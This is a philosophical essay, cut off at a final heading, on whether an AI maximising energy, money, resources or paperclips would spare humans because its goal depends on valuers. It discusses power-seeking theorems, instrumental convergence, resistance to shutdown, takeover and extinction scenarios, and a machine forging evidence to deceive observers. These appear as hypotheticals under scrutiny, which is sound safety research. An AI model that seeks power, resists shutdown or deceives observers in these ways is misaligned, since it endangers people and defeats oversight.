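# Can an objective that depends on valuers defeat itself?

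## The argument and its premises

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a machine which wiped out humanity in pursuit of its objective could defeat that objective. Their argument concerns objectives like energy, money or resources, which people want for what they can do with them. Suppose engineers tell a powerful machine to maximise the energy it controls. It covers the land with collectors, then encloses the Sun, and along the way removes the people because they use energy and take up room. The machine now controls more energy than any civilisation before it, but nobody is left who has a use for it. On this view, the machine has failed by its own standard, and a machine clever enough to do all this would foresee the failure and leave the people alone.

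The dispute depends on whether anything would have value if nobody existed to value it, and on what it takes for an aim to defeat itself. Philosophers were arguing about both questions long before computers existed, so the dispute is only partly about machines.

People who fear such a machine describe a similar scene but draw a different conclusion. *Losing the Future*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI and extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a region ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it. Nothing there may even be conscious. The emptiness makes this future a catastrophe, but the page doesn't treat it as a reason to expect the machine to hold back.

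No founding text sets out the hopeful argument in full, so the version below is reconstructed from scattered statements of it. A "valuer" is a being that can care about things; philosophers dispute whether a valuer must be conscious.

1. The objective depends on valuers.
2. A machine that pursues the objective without limit will remove the valuers.
3. So pursuing the objective without limit defeats it.
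4. A sufficiently capable optimiser would foresee this.
5. So it would spare the valuers.

An optimiser is a system that selects actions by how well it expects them to achieve an objective. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), uses the standard formal version. A utility function $u$ gives each possible outcome a number. Each strategy $s$ open to the agent makes the various outcomes $o$ more or less probable, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

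$$EU(s)=\sum_o p(o\mid s)\,u(o)$$

An agent's final goals are the ends it pursues for their own sake. In this framework they amount to the ranking of outcomes that $u$ encodes, and as Tarsney points out, the framework allows any ranking. (He also calls it a substantive assumption that real agents fit the model, and he is sceptical of arguments that sufficiently optimised agents must.) So if $u$ counts the joules under the machine's control, a plan that yields 12 units with nobody alive ranks above a plan that yields 10 with everybody alive. The calculation doesn't involve what the joules are for, so a defender of the argument has to show how people enter into it.

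Valuers might enter the argument through the first premise, but "depends on valuers" can mean at least four things. The dependence is constitutive if the thing pursued cannot exist without valuers. Money is the usual candidate, since banknotes that nobody accepts are arguably just printed paper. The dependence is evaluative if the thing can exist without valuers but would then be worth nothing. A warehouse of insulin would still hold insulin after the last patient had died, but there would be no good in having it. The dependence is causal if valuers are needed to supply the thing. A machine with the goal of acquiring steel, for example, needs miners and engineers until it has built something to replace them. The dependence is semantic if valuers determine the meaning of the words or symbols that state the goal. If someone tells a machine to keep a house tidy, the people who use the word "tidy"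 determine what counts as tidy.

The effect of the valuers disappearing varies with the type of dependence. Under constitutive dependence, the quantity collapses. Under causal dependence, it falls or stops growing until the machine finds another supplier. Under evaluative dependence, it does not change. Under semantic dependence, it is unclear whether the goal loses its meaning when the speakers disappear or keeps the meaning they gave it.

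The word "defeats" in step three is also ambiguous. It can mean that the resulting world is worthless, that the machine has not achieved its objective, or that the optimiser has reason to stop, and people often confuse these meanings. *Losing the Future* mentions a machine that maximises the number of tiny titanium cubes. If it fills a galaxy with cubes and nothing conscious remains, most people would call the galaxy worthless, yet the machine has achieved its objective extremely well. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a machine must maximise the money in use on an island, and the islanders abandon money and share instead. The machine has failed completely, though the island may be a very good place to live.

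Whether the optimiser has a reason to stop depends on whether the loss shows up in its utility function. A machine that counts money correctly has a reason to keep the people whose acceptance turns paper into money, if acceptance is what does so. A machine that counts cubes has no such reason unless worthlessness as such can move an agent whose goals do not mention worth. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, implies that it need not. Much of the argument's appeal seems to come from inferring that because the emptied world is plainly worthless, the machine must have failed, and so must have had a reason to stop. Evaluative dependence supports only the first of these claims, that the world is worthless.

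### Where versions of the argument appear

In 2012 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, was compiling a survey of responses to that risk. One section, labelled "They Will Need Us", covered the claim that AI is no great danger because it will always need something humans have. The section was nearly empty, though it did include Samuel Butler's suggestion of 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The contributor asked readers for more examples, specifically arguments that killing humans would destroy something irreplaceable, and set aside the economic point that machines might gain by trading with people. Readers offered a few, for instance that machines would study humanity for clues to what alien minds are like.

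In his 2014 essay *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore addresses step four, the claim that a capable machine would notice. He argues that in familiar scenarios where machines do terrible things even though their programmers meant them to be friendly, the machines are too incoherent to be plausible. His argument resembles the idea that a brilliant machine could not overlook the pointlessness of energy without users, but it does not depend on any claim about valuers.

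A related argument assumes the opposite of the first premise. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would recognise value as an objective feature of the world, somewhat as it is an objective fact that a sphere encloses the most volume for its surface area. If the post is right, value does not depend on anyone's preferences, and a world without valuers could still contain plenty of it. One commenter agreed that a superintelligence would discern elegance but denied that elegance makes anything valuable. This seems correct as far as it goes, since recognising a property does not require caring about it.

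*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) is closer to the argument, though it concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is itself sentient. It suggests that such machines may envy the human capacity for embodied and emotional experience and value people as "creators of meaning". These machines value human subjectivity from the start, so the suggestion does not cover a machine whose objective is energy.

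*How Sad Would an ASI Feel For Destroying Humanity* (2026), an obscure personal web page, comes closest to stating the argument directly. It argues that no fact can logically produce a value, so values originate in agents, and humanity is the largest known pool of them. Destroying humanity would therefore remove the source of new final goals and leave the machine with a static utility function that cannot adapt to whatever it finds in the cosmos. However, an optimiser would regard this as a loss only if it already wanted new goals, which it normally would not. Tarsney lists preserving one's final goals among the things that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to want, because an agent that switches to wanting something else will usually produce less of what it wants now.

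### Whether unlimited pursuit removes the valuers

Step two needs little theory for a machine that maximises energy. People, farms and cities all consume energy, and living things store it. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on why an AI indifferent to sentient life would destroy it, points out that the biosphere holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another.

Someone might object that a machine with the Solar System to work with could easily leave the Earth alone, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that the machine starts out on Earth, with oceans it could use as coolant and matter it could turn into probes, and that every delay puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Even if sparing the Earth took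 few resources, that would not give the machine a reason to do it unless it cared at least a little about what it would be preserving.

For other objectives, step two relies on a thesis called instrumental convergence. Bostrom formulated it in 2012 as the claim that certain intermediate goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists self-preservation, control over the environment and self-improvement among these goals, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same claim about power, resources and the ability to survive. If the thesis holds, a machine told to cure a disease or to prove theorems would also seek energy, and would come into conflict with people over it.

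Tarsney defends part of this. He counts one position as more powerful than another if an agent in it can bring about everything it could from the other and more, and he shows that an optimiser with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other. On a stricter definition, the more powerful position must also let the agent start from any odds available in the other position and shift them in any direction, and then every optimiser that is not indifferent among all outcomes will choose it. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power fit the stricter definition with some idealisation. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose, because different agents want different powers. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few terrible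 ones, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of getting the few it likes. Convergence predicts most about agents within reach of absolute power, like the one in the energy story.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is more sceptical. He separates three claims that are all called instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that some means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit adds that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument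 for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but people who make it tend to offer evidence for Goal Realization.

Several mathematical results, known as power-seeking theorems, are meant to help. In the best known, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state $s$ is, roughly, how well the agent could expect to do from there on, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

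$$\text{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_{R\sim c}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ assigns a reward to each state, $c$ is a probability distribution over such assignments, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $V^*_R$ is the discounted total that the best policy would earn. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the agent's current state. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of all the options that another offers, then it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is typically a single state that leads nowhere, so it fares worse than states with more options under most shufflings.

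Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown differs from setting out to disempower anyone. He also doubts that shufflings predict behaviour. An agent that assigns 3 to being shut down and no more than 2 to anything else will favour shutdown, even if swapping its 3 with one of its 1s would have sent it into a room to carry on. His neatest objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, then by the same theorem, going there and staying is favoured. So either designers could tame dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

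*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier paper by Thorstad, examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources among regions of the universe. The agent will strip any region it is indifferent to if doing so yields a gain elsewhere. It will also strip a region it cares about for any gain greater than $c$, if the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most $c$ to it. Thorstad finds this plausible and unsurprising. He cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, for example, and grinds them up every morning. But the model gives no reason to expect designers to attach a low weight to the region where the humans live. He also raises what he calls the wise fool problem, that theorists treat these agents as wise enough to overpower humanity and too foolish to respond to the reasons against it. Believers in step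 four will welcome this objection, but Thorstad is only asking for an argument that the machines would ignore such reasons, not proving that they would heed them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different kind of doubt. It suggests that obsession with a single goal would confine an agent to a narrow niche, and that an intelligence stays adaptive by balancing many values. If so, the energy maximiser may be a poor model of anything able to take over a planet.

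These doubts help the argument from valuers less than they seem to. If step two is false, humanity may well survive, but not because of steps three to five. The argument matters only for a machine that would have removed everyone if it had not thought about what its objective was for.

The argument also requires a more complete removal of humans than most of this literature discusses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that permanent disempowerment is compatible with biological survival and even material prosperity, and a case for extinction has to explain why scattered populations would fail to adapt and survive. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem*, a reply to an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that people deal with many threats without exterminating them, for example by vaccinating against diseases and building fences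 against large animals. A few thousand humans behind a fence would still have a use for energy, so a machine that accepted every step of the argument might conclude that keeping a few thousand was enough.

### The claim that machines will find people useful

The version based on causal dependence is the most popular, because people can state it without settling what value is. *AI Needs Us?* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants to maximise its knowledge. The post argues that human beings are too complex to simulate perfectly, and that a model is never the same as the thing it represents, so the machine would have to keep real people to learn about them. *Living with AGI* proposes that a machine might keep a small population of human caretakers as a backup in case of disaster. In *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, learned bees in 10,000 BC worry that *Homo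 sapiens* will subjugate or eradicate them. Bees have survived, but many live in hives that people own, so being useful to something more powerful can closely resemble being livestock.

The usual reply is that people are rarely the most efficient means to anything. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites chess, where a human-machine team plays better than a human alone but worse than the machine alone, and medicine, where doctors who consult an AI often do worse than the AI by itself. If a superintelligence wanted diverse perspectives, it could design minds that are more varied than human ones and need fewer resources to run. A reader of *Living with AGI* similarly objected that the caretakers seemed a surprisingly inefficient choice for a machine able to design its own backups.

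Chess and diagnosis only weakly support a claim about almost every problem, but the reply doesn't need them. How useful people are depends on the alternatives, and a capable machine is good at making alternatives. The reason to keep people therefore weakens as the machine improves, which is a problem for the argument because its fourth step requires a very capable machine. The knowledge version does somewhat better because it concerns information about humans in particular. Still, a machine whose goal is knowledge in general can find complexity it cannot simulate in any ocean or rainforest, and would have to weigh what it could learn from living people against what it could learn with the resources they use. If a goal includes people themselves, the efficiency reply fails, since no substitute is a more efficient way of having people. But that goal depends on people constitutively, rather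 than because they are useful.

### The argument from possible future observers

Some writers argue that the machine also has reason for restraint because it cannot be sure it is alone. Other civilisations with powerful machines of their own may exist or arise later, or its world may be a simulation that a more advanced intelligence is running as a test. Observers who learned that it had destroyed its makers might treat it as a threat and refuse to deal with it. *How Sad Would an ASI Feel For Destroying Humanity* includes this argument alongside its claim about the origin of values, stating that killing eight billion agents would broadcast a permanent "defection-first" signal, where "defection" is the game theory term for betraying a partner.

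In its simplest form, the argument is a wager. Let $p$ be the probability that someone able to punish the machine finds out that it didn't spare humanity, $L$ what the machine would then lose, and $c$ what it would give up by sparing humanity. The machine should spare people if $pL>c$, and since $c$ may be tiny by cosmic standards, even a small $p$ could be enough. The argument also depends on how the machine makes decisions. If it considers only what its actions cause, it needs sparing people to lead to a reward in some way. A machine that expects others built like it to reason as it does has a further motive, because if it shows restraint, it can expect them to do the same, and it may benefit from that.

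The wager could fail if distant observers find it hard to check how a species is faring and evidence is easy to forge, because the machine could then kill everyone and forge the evidence. The keepers of a simulation might also prefer ruthless machines to gentle ones, and it is hard to say how a machine should estimate the odds. But however strong the wager is, it does not use the first premise of the argument from valuers. A machine whose objective was the number of titanium cubes could accept the wager, because hostile neighbours would leave it with fewer cubes. It would no longer have that reason if it became certain that nobody was watching.

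## Whether energy, resources, money and paperclips depend on valuers

The argument from valuers is strongest for objectives that depend constitutively on valuers, meaning that the thing pursued can't exist without them. Money seemed to be a candidate, while titanium cubes clearly weren't. Most objectives are harder to classify because the same word can have both a purely physical definition and one that involves people. Which definition a particular machine uses depends on what determines the meaning of its goal.

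### Energy

If "maximise energy" referred to all the energy there is, the machine would have nothing to do. Rudolf Clausius wrote in 1865 that the energy of the universe is constant (cited in Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, 2019). Cosmologists disagree about what total energy means in an expanding universe, but a machine could hardly increase it in any case. So the instruction has to mean either the energy the machine controls or the work it could get out of that energy. Control requires a controller, but the machine can be that controller.

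Energy controlled and work available can differ enormously. The North Atlantic contains a vast amount of heat, but a ship can't run its engines on it, because everything around the ship is at much the same temperature. Engineers call the work available exergy. Ohio University's *Exergy*, a textbook chapter, defines it as the maximum work potential of a system at a given state in a specified environment. Once the system has come to equilibrium with that environment, it is in what engineers call the dead state and can do no more work. For a quantity of heat $Q$ from a source at temperature $T$, with surroundings at $T_0$ (both in kelvin, which count from absolute zero), the most work anyone can extract is

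$$W_{\max}=Q\left(1-\frac{T_0}{T}\right)$$

The engineering school Mines Paris calls the term in brackets the Carnot factor. For 1,000 joules of heat at 600 K, with surroundings at 300 K, the factor is one half, so the heat yields at most 500 joules of work.

Better engineering would not recover the other 500 joules. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what one can observe of it. A body that gives up heat loses entropy equal to the heat divided by its temperature, so the hot source loses 1,000/600, or about 1.67 joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the engine has to pass at least that much entropy to the surroundings, which at 300 K takes 500 joules of heat. If the surroundings were also at 600 K, the same heat would yield no work, and in deep space, at about 3 K, it would yield up to 995 joules. Exergy can also come from differences in pressure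 or chemical concentration, or from any other departure from equilibrium with the environment, according to Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia.

Exergy therefore depends on the surroundings, but the surroundings can be lifeless rock. Textbooks often describe exergy as "useful" energy, meaning only that it could turn a shaft or lift a weight, whether or not anyone wants that done.

A machine that maximised its stock of exergy would behave strangely, and not in ways that benefit people. Every real process destroys some exergy, so the machine would try to limit these losses. Living creatures constantly use up exergy, so feeding eight billion people would be a continuous loss.

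### Whether entropy depends on the experimenter

Physics also gives a more serious reason to think that available work depends on people. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) stressed that entropy is "anthropomorphic". He credited the remark to the physicist Eugene Wigner, according to *Illusory Decoherence* (2012). *What is Information?* (2016) quotes Jaynes's explanation that entropy is a property of "the particular experiments you or I choose to perform". If entropy is anthropomorphic, exergy must be too, since calculating exergy requires entropy.

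In 1965, Jaynes gave the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments on it involves temperature, pressure and volume, while another involves temperature, strain and electric polarisation. The entropy is a different function in each case, and Jaynes thought it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy before specifying the variables.

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, gave an example that bears directly on how much work is available. Suppose that argon comes in two kinds, alike in every way except that one of them dissolves in an element nobody has yet discovered, which he calls Whifnium. A box has one kind on the left and the other on the right. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. Physicists today would say that nothing of thermodynamic interest had happened. In the next century, physicists who have Whifnium will say that the entropy rose by

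$$\Delta S=-nR\,[\,f\ln f+(1-f)\ln(1-f)\,]$$

where $n$ is the amount of gas in moles, $R$ is the gas constant and $f$ is the fraction that belongs to the first kind. The atoms might follow exactly the same paths in both centuries. But the later physicists can do something new. With one piston of Whifnium and another of a companion element, Whafnium, each of which lets one kind of argon through while the other kind pushes it along, they can extract work of $T\Delta S$ from the mixing. For one mole, half of each kind, at 300 K, this comes to about 1,730 joules. An onlooker who didn't know about the two kinds of argon would see heat turn entirely into work, in apparent breach of the second law of thermodynamics.

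So the available work depends on what somebody knows and can control. Jaynes compares it to the number of fish you can catch, which is an objective fact even though it depends on how much you know about the behaviour of fish. A machine with the two pistons gets its 1,730 joules whether or not any creature ever benefits from them, and it would still have the pistons after the last human physicist died.

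An experimenter's interests can influence which variables are chosen, but they don't determine the values of those variables. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes intelligent creatures as starting from variables that they can observe and that interest them, which is about as close as thermodynamics comes to involving valuers. Similarly, surveyors get a much larger figure for Mauna Kea if they measure from the sea floor instead of sea level, but neither figure depends on whether anyone likes the mountain. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* defends a similar view, that large-scale variables evolve in the same way whether or not anyone looks at them.

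Some physicists would not concede even as much as Jaynes does. Goldstein and colleagues define the entropy of a system by its actual state $X$, the positions and velocities of all its particles:

$$S_B(X)=k\log \operatorname{vol}\Gamma(X)$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $\Gamma(X)$ is the set of states that look the same as $X$ on a large scale, and "vol" measures how much of the space of possible states that set takes up. They admit that "look the same" has no unique precise definition, but suggest that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows. They also deny that a measure of an observer's beliefs could serve as thermodynamic entropy. Neither their view nor Jaynes's makes entropy depend on anyone caring about anything. On their view, a star has an entropy even with nobody around, while on Jaynes's it has one for each set of variables that a person or a machine might manipulate.

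### Energy as an ideal

People have nevertheless tried to build an ethics on energy. Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909, believed that energy was the basic reality behind everything. In 1912 he published a book on the "energetic imperative", which was to waste no energy but turn it to use. He judged civilisations by how efficiently they converted raw energy into forms that served human purposes. His ethics therefore gives little support to the machine that encloses the Sun. Waste and use both presuppose purposes, and sunlight that falls on an empty planet is wasted only if somebody could have used it.

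The sociologist Max Weber had already attacked Ostwald's energetics in a long, often sarcastic review in 1909. He objected that Ostwald had inflated the concepts of one science into a worldview and passed off his own value judgements as findings. He also argued that a mechanised process can use more energy than the hand labour it replaces, once the coal is counted, and businesses will still choose it because it costs less. Costs reflect what people want and what is scarce, so progress can't be measured by energy use alone.

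The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen took thermodynamics more seriously than most economists, but he still concluded that economic value depends on valuers. *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) describes the economy, in purely physical terms, as turning low-entropy materials and energy into high-entropy waste. Since producing waste can't be the purpose of an economy, he concluded that its true product is immaterial, namely the enjoyment of life. Low entropy is necessary for economic value but not sufficient, and he gave poisonous mushrooms as an example of something that has low entropy but no economic value.

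If everyone died, the materials and waste in Georgescu-Roegen's account would still exist, but the product, enjoyment, would not. For a machine that counts joules, this is only evaluative dependence, and the machine's score would not change. A machine whose objective was enjoyment would need someone to feel it, but nobody would call that machine an energy maximiser.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants to speed up technological progress, and it has brought the ethics of energy into arguments about AI. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous writers Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base the movement on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. They take this work to show that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (roughly, energy that can do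 work) and convert it to more entropy. They urge people to follow this "will of the universe" instead of fighting it.

Their text is inconsistent about what the free energy is for. In one place matter converts it to entropy, and in another civilisations convert it to "utility at grander and grander scales". A dead planet can produce entropy, but whether it can produce utility depends on what utility is. They often seem to use the word for whatever helps a system maintain and copy itself, which could apply to a bacterium or a corporation as well as to a person.

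They profess no particular allegiance to biological life, but they don't look forward to an empty universe. They expect consciousness to appear once intelligence passes a certain threshold, and they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are capable but have no experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. If this prediction is right, their future will contain valuers. But they give little support for it, and if consciousness uses energy without improving performance, competition would tend to remove it.

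Critics often take e/acc to value entropy for its own sake. Yudkowsky has summarised Jezos as happy so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would. A reader of *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay that quotes this summary, objected that Jezos doesn't believe this. The reader compared entropy in e/acc to money in Objectivism, the philosophy of Ayn Rand, where money is a strong signal that you are on the right track rather than a good in itself. On that reading, e/acc is compatible with the view that energy without valuers is worthless.

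It does, however, need the signal to be reliable. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post on the physics, gives reasons to doubt that it is. A plot with a tree and a plot of bare soil receive the same sunlight and turn nearly all of it into heat in the end, so they produce entropy at about the same rate. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it absorbs and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet nothing lives there. The post accepts England's derivation but questions whether it supports sweeping claims about life in the universe. It also repeats an objection much like Weber's, that even if nature did favour unchecked growth, people needn't go along with it, any more than they accepted high infant mortality. If a designer made the signal itself an optimiser's objective, the optimiser would pursue entropy on Mercury as readily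 as anywhere else.

### Resources

Whether something is a resource may depend on people as well as its physical properties. The economist Erich Zimmermann argued in *World Resources and Industries* (1933) that a substance is "neutral stuff" and becomes a resource only when someone has a want and the ability to satisfy it with that substance. Uranium ore had few uses beyond colouring glass and supplying radium until the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. It then became one of the most sought-after minerals in the world, although the ore had not changed.

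Zimmermann was writing about human wants, but his account would also work for non-human ones. Grass is a resource for a cow. If "wanting" telescopes means only having plans to build them, then sand is a resource for a machine with such plans, because it can be made into lenses. In this sense of "want", there would still be resources after people were gone, for as long as the machine kept planning.

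Suppose instead that wanting requires some feeling or concern. If the machine has that, it is a valuer, and resources will exist for as long as it does. The first premise of the argument from valuers is then true, but the machine can satisfy it by surviving. The death of everyone else turns the machine's stockpile back into neutral stuff only if the machine lacks wants in this richer sense.

A machine whose only final goal is to have resources faces an odder problem. A resource is useful for some purpose, and here the purpose is getting more resources. Coal counts because it runs pumps, and pumps count because they drain the mines that yield coal. Coal and pumps fit this definition together, but so do oxen and wheat, and so does an empty list, since if nothing is a resource, nothing can help to get one. The definition can't settle which things are resources unless there is also a want for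 something other than resources.

A designer who noticed this could make the objective physical by listing specific resources, such as steel, silicon and exergy. Or the designer could name a beneficiary, as in "resources available to people". The objective would then depend on people, but only because the designer had included them. The wording would still need care, because a machine that maximised resources per person could double its score by killing half the population, and would have no reason to stop until only one person was left.

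### Money

John Searle gives the best-known philosophical account of money in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A screwdriver turns screws because of its physical structure, but a banknote buys bread because people collectively accept that paper of a certain kind has a certain status. That status carries powers, such as paying for things and settling debts. In Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", notes that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). If he is right, money depends constitutively on beings who can accept a status.

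But an engineer who wants a machine to make money is unlikely to program Searle's formula. The easiest thing to program is a number in a bank's ledger, which is a physical state of a computer and can persist or grow with nobody alive. The philosopher Barry Smith raised a related objection to Searle, that most modern money has no paper or metal to which a status could attach. Searle came to treat the electronic traces in bank computers as representations of money, not as the money itself. On that view, a machine that writes another trillion into its account has changed a record without making any money, but it has still achieved its objective if the objective was the number.

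An objective that refers to purchasing power, unlike one that counts ledger entries, depends on prices. Economists measure the purchasing power of a sum of money as $M/P$, where $M$ is the sum and $P$ is the price of a standard basket of goods. If every balance and every price doubles, a machine that counts ledger entries doubles its score, but one that counts purchasing power gains nothing. If everyone dies, $M$ stays the same, but nobody is selling the basket, so $P$ and $M/P$ are undefined. A careless designer might let the program keep using the last recorded price, and then the score would stay the same after extinction. A careful designer would make the score drop to zero, and a capable optimiser would predict this and make sure some sellers remained.

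The sellers might not have to be people. Software already trades shares without a human approving each sale, and a machine could write a million programs that hand over steel in return for its coins. Whether the coins would then be money depends on whether programs can collectively accept them as money. Searle would say they can't, because he ties collective acceptance to minds and denies that running a program is enough to have one. An economist who asks only whether the coins buy steel might count them as money.

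Money probably doesn't remain money if all acceptance of it lies in the past, although that acceptance can be general and dormant. Searle discusses a dollar bill that falls through a crack in the floor at the printing works, so that nobody ever uses it or thinks about it. He says it is still money because people accept the kind of thing it is. Money also remains money at night when a whole country is asleep, since people would take it in the morning. In November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The next morning the notes had the same ink and the same history, but most shops no longer had to take them. A Roman denarius in a museum is no longer money either, even though nobody alive today ever rejected it. This is a reason to doubt that dollars would still be money after an extinction just because nobody had withdrawn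 their acceptance.

### Paperclips

Bostrom used paperclips in 2003 to illustrate how a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal might turn the Earth, and then ever larger parts of space, into factories. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the imaginary machine a more exact goal. Its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If clip $i$ lasts $t_i$ seconds, then

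$$U=\sum_i t_i$$

so a clip that lasts a thousand years counts for as much as a thousand clips that last one year each.

Because the goal counts seconds, the machine's total depends heavily on whether a paperclip stays a paperclip. Suppose the machine has $10^{20}$ clips that will last a billion years, and the last person dies today. If the clips remain paperclips, all of those future seconds count toward the goal. If they become bent wire, none of those seconds count, and the machine loses nearly all of the total it would have had.

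If a paperclip is defined by its shape, it can exist without valuers. The definition might specify a double loop of steel wire, of a certain size and springy enough to grip ten sheets of paper. A clip has this physical capacity even in a galaxy without paper.

Many philosophers who write about artefacts would call this a bad definition. It admits a wire that a landslide bent into a double loop, and it excludes a plastic clip of unusual design. Risto Hilpinen argued in the early 1990s that an artefact must have an author, whose intention to make something of a certain kind explains the artefact's existence and some of its properties. Hilpinen also required that the attempt succeed to some degree and that the author accept the result. Amie Thomasson similarly holds that a thing belongs to an artefact kind only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make something of that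 kind, and the maker's idea of the kind largely matches that of earlier makers, if there were any.

These accounts require makers with intentions. The machine might qualify, since it bends wire in order to produce paperclips and discards the failures. If it doesn't qualify because it has no mind, the engineers who designed the first clip could count as the makers of all the copies. Either way, the intention is required for making the clip. In an earlier book, *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999), Thomasson distinguishes between depending on something to come into existence and depending on it at every moment of existence. A Viking sword is still a sword even though its smith and everyone who fought with it are dead. Paperclips, unlike dollars, seem to resemble swords in this respect.

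A defender of the argument from valuers could draw further support from a 2014 paper in which Thomasson adds that the makers of public artefacts intend them to be recognisable as things that people ought to treat in certain ways, as a chair is for sitting on. A machine alone in the universe may be unable to form that intention, because it knows that nobody will ever recognise the clip, and on a common view one can't intend what one is certain will not happen. Clips made after the extinction would then be imitations, unlike the genuine ones made before it. A machine with this concept of a paperclip would have a reason to keep someone alive who could recognise its clips. But its designers would have had to build a disputed metaphysical theory into its paperclip counter, when a description of the wire would have been enough.

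They could also define paperclips by actual use, as things currently holding somebody's papers together. The objective would then depend on people at every moment, though it would exclude clips in unopened boxes. This definition would not make the machine safe to live with, because it would raise its score by keeping as many people as possible clipping as much paper as possible.

The table compares a physical definition of each objective with one that involves valuers, and shows how the last person's death affects the machine's score.

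| Objective | Physical definition | Effect on the score | Valuer-involving definition | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Exergy: the work that the machine could extract, given its surroundings | None, or a small gain, since people no longer use any | Energy that contributes to the enjoyment of life | Falls to zero, unless something else can enjoy life |
| Resources | Tonnes of listed materials, such as steel and silicon | None | Whatever serves someone's wants, given their abilities | Falls to zero, unless the machine's own wants count |
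| Money | The number in a bank ledger | None | Purchasing power | Becomes undefined or zero, unless machines can be the sellers |
| Paperclips | Wire of a certain shape, size and springiness | None | Products of a maker's intention to make paperclips | Existing clips still count; new ones may not, if making one requires an audience |

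## Whether value comes from valuers

The energy stored around an enclosed Sun would still be there after the last person died. Whether that energy or anything else would then have any value is a question for metaethics, the philosophical study of what value is and where it comes from.

Someone who says that nothing matters unless it matters to somebody could mean either of two claims. The source claim is that things have value because valuers value them. The bearer claim is that only valuers and their experiences have value for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else. Neither claim implies the other. A gardener may think that roses are valuable only because people love them, and still think that they are valuable for their own sake, not just for the pleasure of looking at them. She accepts the source claim and rejects the bearer claim. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure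 is good in itself, accepts the bearer claim. But he rejects the source claim if he also thinks that pleasure would be good even if everyone despised it.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, tests whether value comes from valuers with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love a thing because it is good, or is it good because they love it? An umpire who calls "Out!" is reporting something that has already happened, and may be wrong. A boss who shouts "Out!" at an employee is ending the job, not reporting that it has ended. Value comes from valuers if valuing is like the boss's shout, but not if it is like the umpire's call.

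### Beautiful worlds that nobody sees

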